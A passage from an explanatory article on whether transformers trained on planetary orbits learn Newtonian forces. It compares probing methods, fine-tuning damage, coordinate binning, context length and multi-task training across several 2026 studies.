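The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received the masses while the transformer had to infer them from orbits. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass barely affects its path around a much heavier star, so almost nothing about it can be inferred from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motion. Its fitted law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), was still wrong.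 Missing information about mass therefore can't be the whole explanation. It also can't explain the poor force vectors in our solar system, because those were scaled separately for each planet.

### Does fine-tuning damage the representation?

The probe fine-tunes all of a network's weights, so it could damage the representation it is supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment to test this. They kept the trained transformer frozen and fitted a linear probe for force to its activations. They compared the linear probe with a fully fine-tuned copy of the transformer on 50 sets of systems outside the training distribution.

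| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Afterwards, the neurons whose weights had changed most carried less information about speed and distance, but information about mass remained. According to Internò and colleagues, the network had encoded the physics and the test erased it.

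Coverage may explain some of this damage. The fine-tuning data came from systems whose star always had the same mass, while the original training data included a wide range of masses. Any test system whose star has a different mass therefore lies outside the support of the fine-tuning data. If the frozen probe was trained on more varied systems, part of its advantage came from better data rather than from freezing the network. A correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variation in force unexplained, so the frozen network's representation of force was good but not exact.

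Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained networks to simulate a supernova, and none of them learned to predict it well. A probe on the frozen network predicted total internal energy with an average error of 140%, which correctly indicated a poor representation. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned the quantity during fine-tuning.

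Some of Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that damage from fine-tuning is only a partial explanation. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.775 on R-IB and 0.585 on D-IB after 10 updates, similar to its scores of 0.703 and 0.624 after 100. Raising the number of labeled examples from 100 to 500 didn't solve the problem either. D-IB improved to 0.853 but R-IB fell to 0.578, so the model gave more varied answers but was less consistent between histories that reach the same board.

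They also tried three language models of the time without fine-tuning. In each prompt, they gave 450 positions from an orbit and the force at 10 of them, without saying that these 10 values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. These models had not been trained specifically on orbits, so their failure is only indirect evidence about the transformer.

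The disagreement is partly about what the test should measure. Vafa and colleagues want to know how a model behaves when people adapt it to new tasks, commonly by fine-tuning, while Internò and colleagues want to know what the model contains before anyone changes it. A network can contain a good estimate of force and still fail to use it when fine-tuned on a few examples.

### Ellipses or forces

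In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked which changes to a transformer would lead it to represent forces. They began with the original model's input, in which each of the 7,000 coordinate bins was a separate symbol with a random initial vector. The network therefore had to learn which bins were neighbours. In the trained model that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86. Plotted using these readouts, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clusters.

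Liu and colleagues suspected that coverage of the bins mattered and tested this on simple sine waves. The error of the learned map, 1 − R², was proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same accuracy. But improvements slowed once the data were plentiful, and the original orbit data contain about 1.4 million examples per bin on average. Using fewer bins helped far more than adding data.

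A model that uses continuous coordinates does not need to learn a map, but its small errors accumulate quickly when it generates an orbit. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to predict from imperfect histories. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous prediction was more accurate than prediction with bins at every training set size they tried.

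Even then, the transformer represented force precisely only when Liu and colleagues limited how much of the past it could see. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from models trained on the same orbits.

| Positions the model could see | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force. A model that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. A model that sees only two has to use the planet's position and velocity to work out how its motion will change. The model that saw 100 positions made more accurate predictions, perhaps because fitting many points averages out the noise. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore have selected the one that represented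 force less accurately.

Calling the ellipse the wrong state would be misleading, however. The star's mass is constant in these data, so the planet's position and velocity determine the ellipse, and the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the force. Either description is enough to predict the orbit. They differ in which new questions are easy to answer from them, but the prediction loss doesn't depend on that difference.

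The remedy also depends on knowing some of the physics, because two positions are enough only when every star has the same mass, as in the simplified data. In the original data, a planet's position and velocity would not be enough to determine its star's pull, so the model would need at least one more position. Liu and colleagues also measured the representations with linear probes, but a model that represents force precisely might still lose that information during fine-tuning. Running the inductive bias probe on the models with short and long views would show whether the difference affects how they learn.

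### Adding tasks instead of data

Training for more than prediction can also influence the representation. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained orbit transformers to estimate angular momentum as well as the next position. This improved the orbits the models generated, even though the researchers discarded the extra output after training. But across their experiments, more accurate estimates of a physical quantity did not always lead to better long-range forecasts.

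The new targets don't have to include the state itself. Using maps of real cities, Park trained separate transformers on single tasks, such as calculating distances or angles between cities. Most models learned their own task well, but their internal maps looked very different. Distance training produced thread-like structures, while angle training produced a surface resembling a map. When each model learned two or three tasks, the representations became much more alike, even between models with no task in common. On a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and overall size, their similarity levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. The cities were the same throughout, so the change came from what the models had to compute about them.
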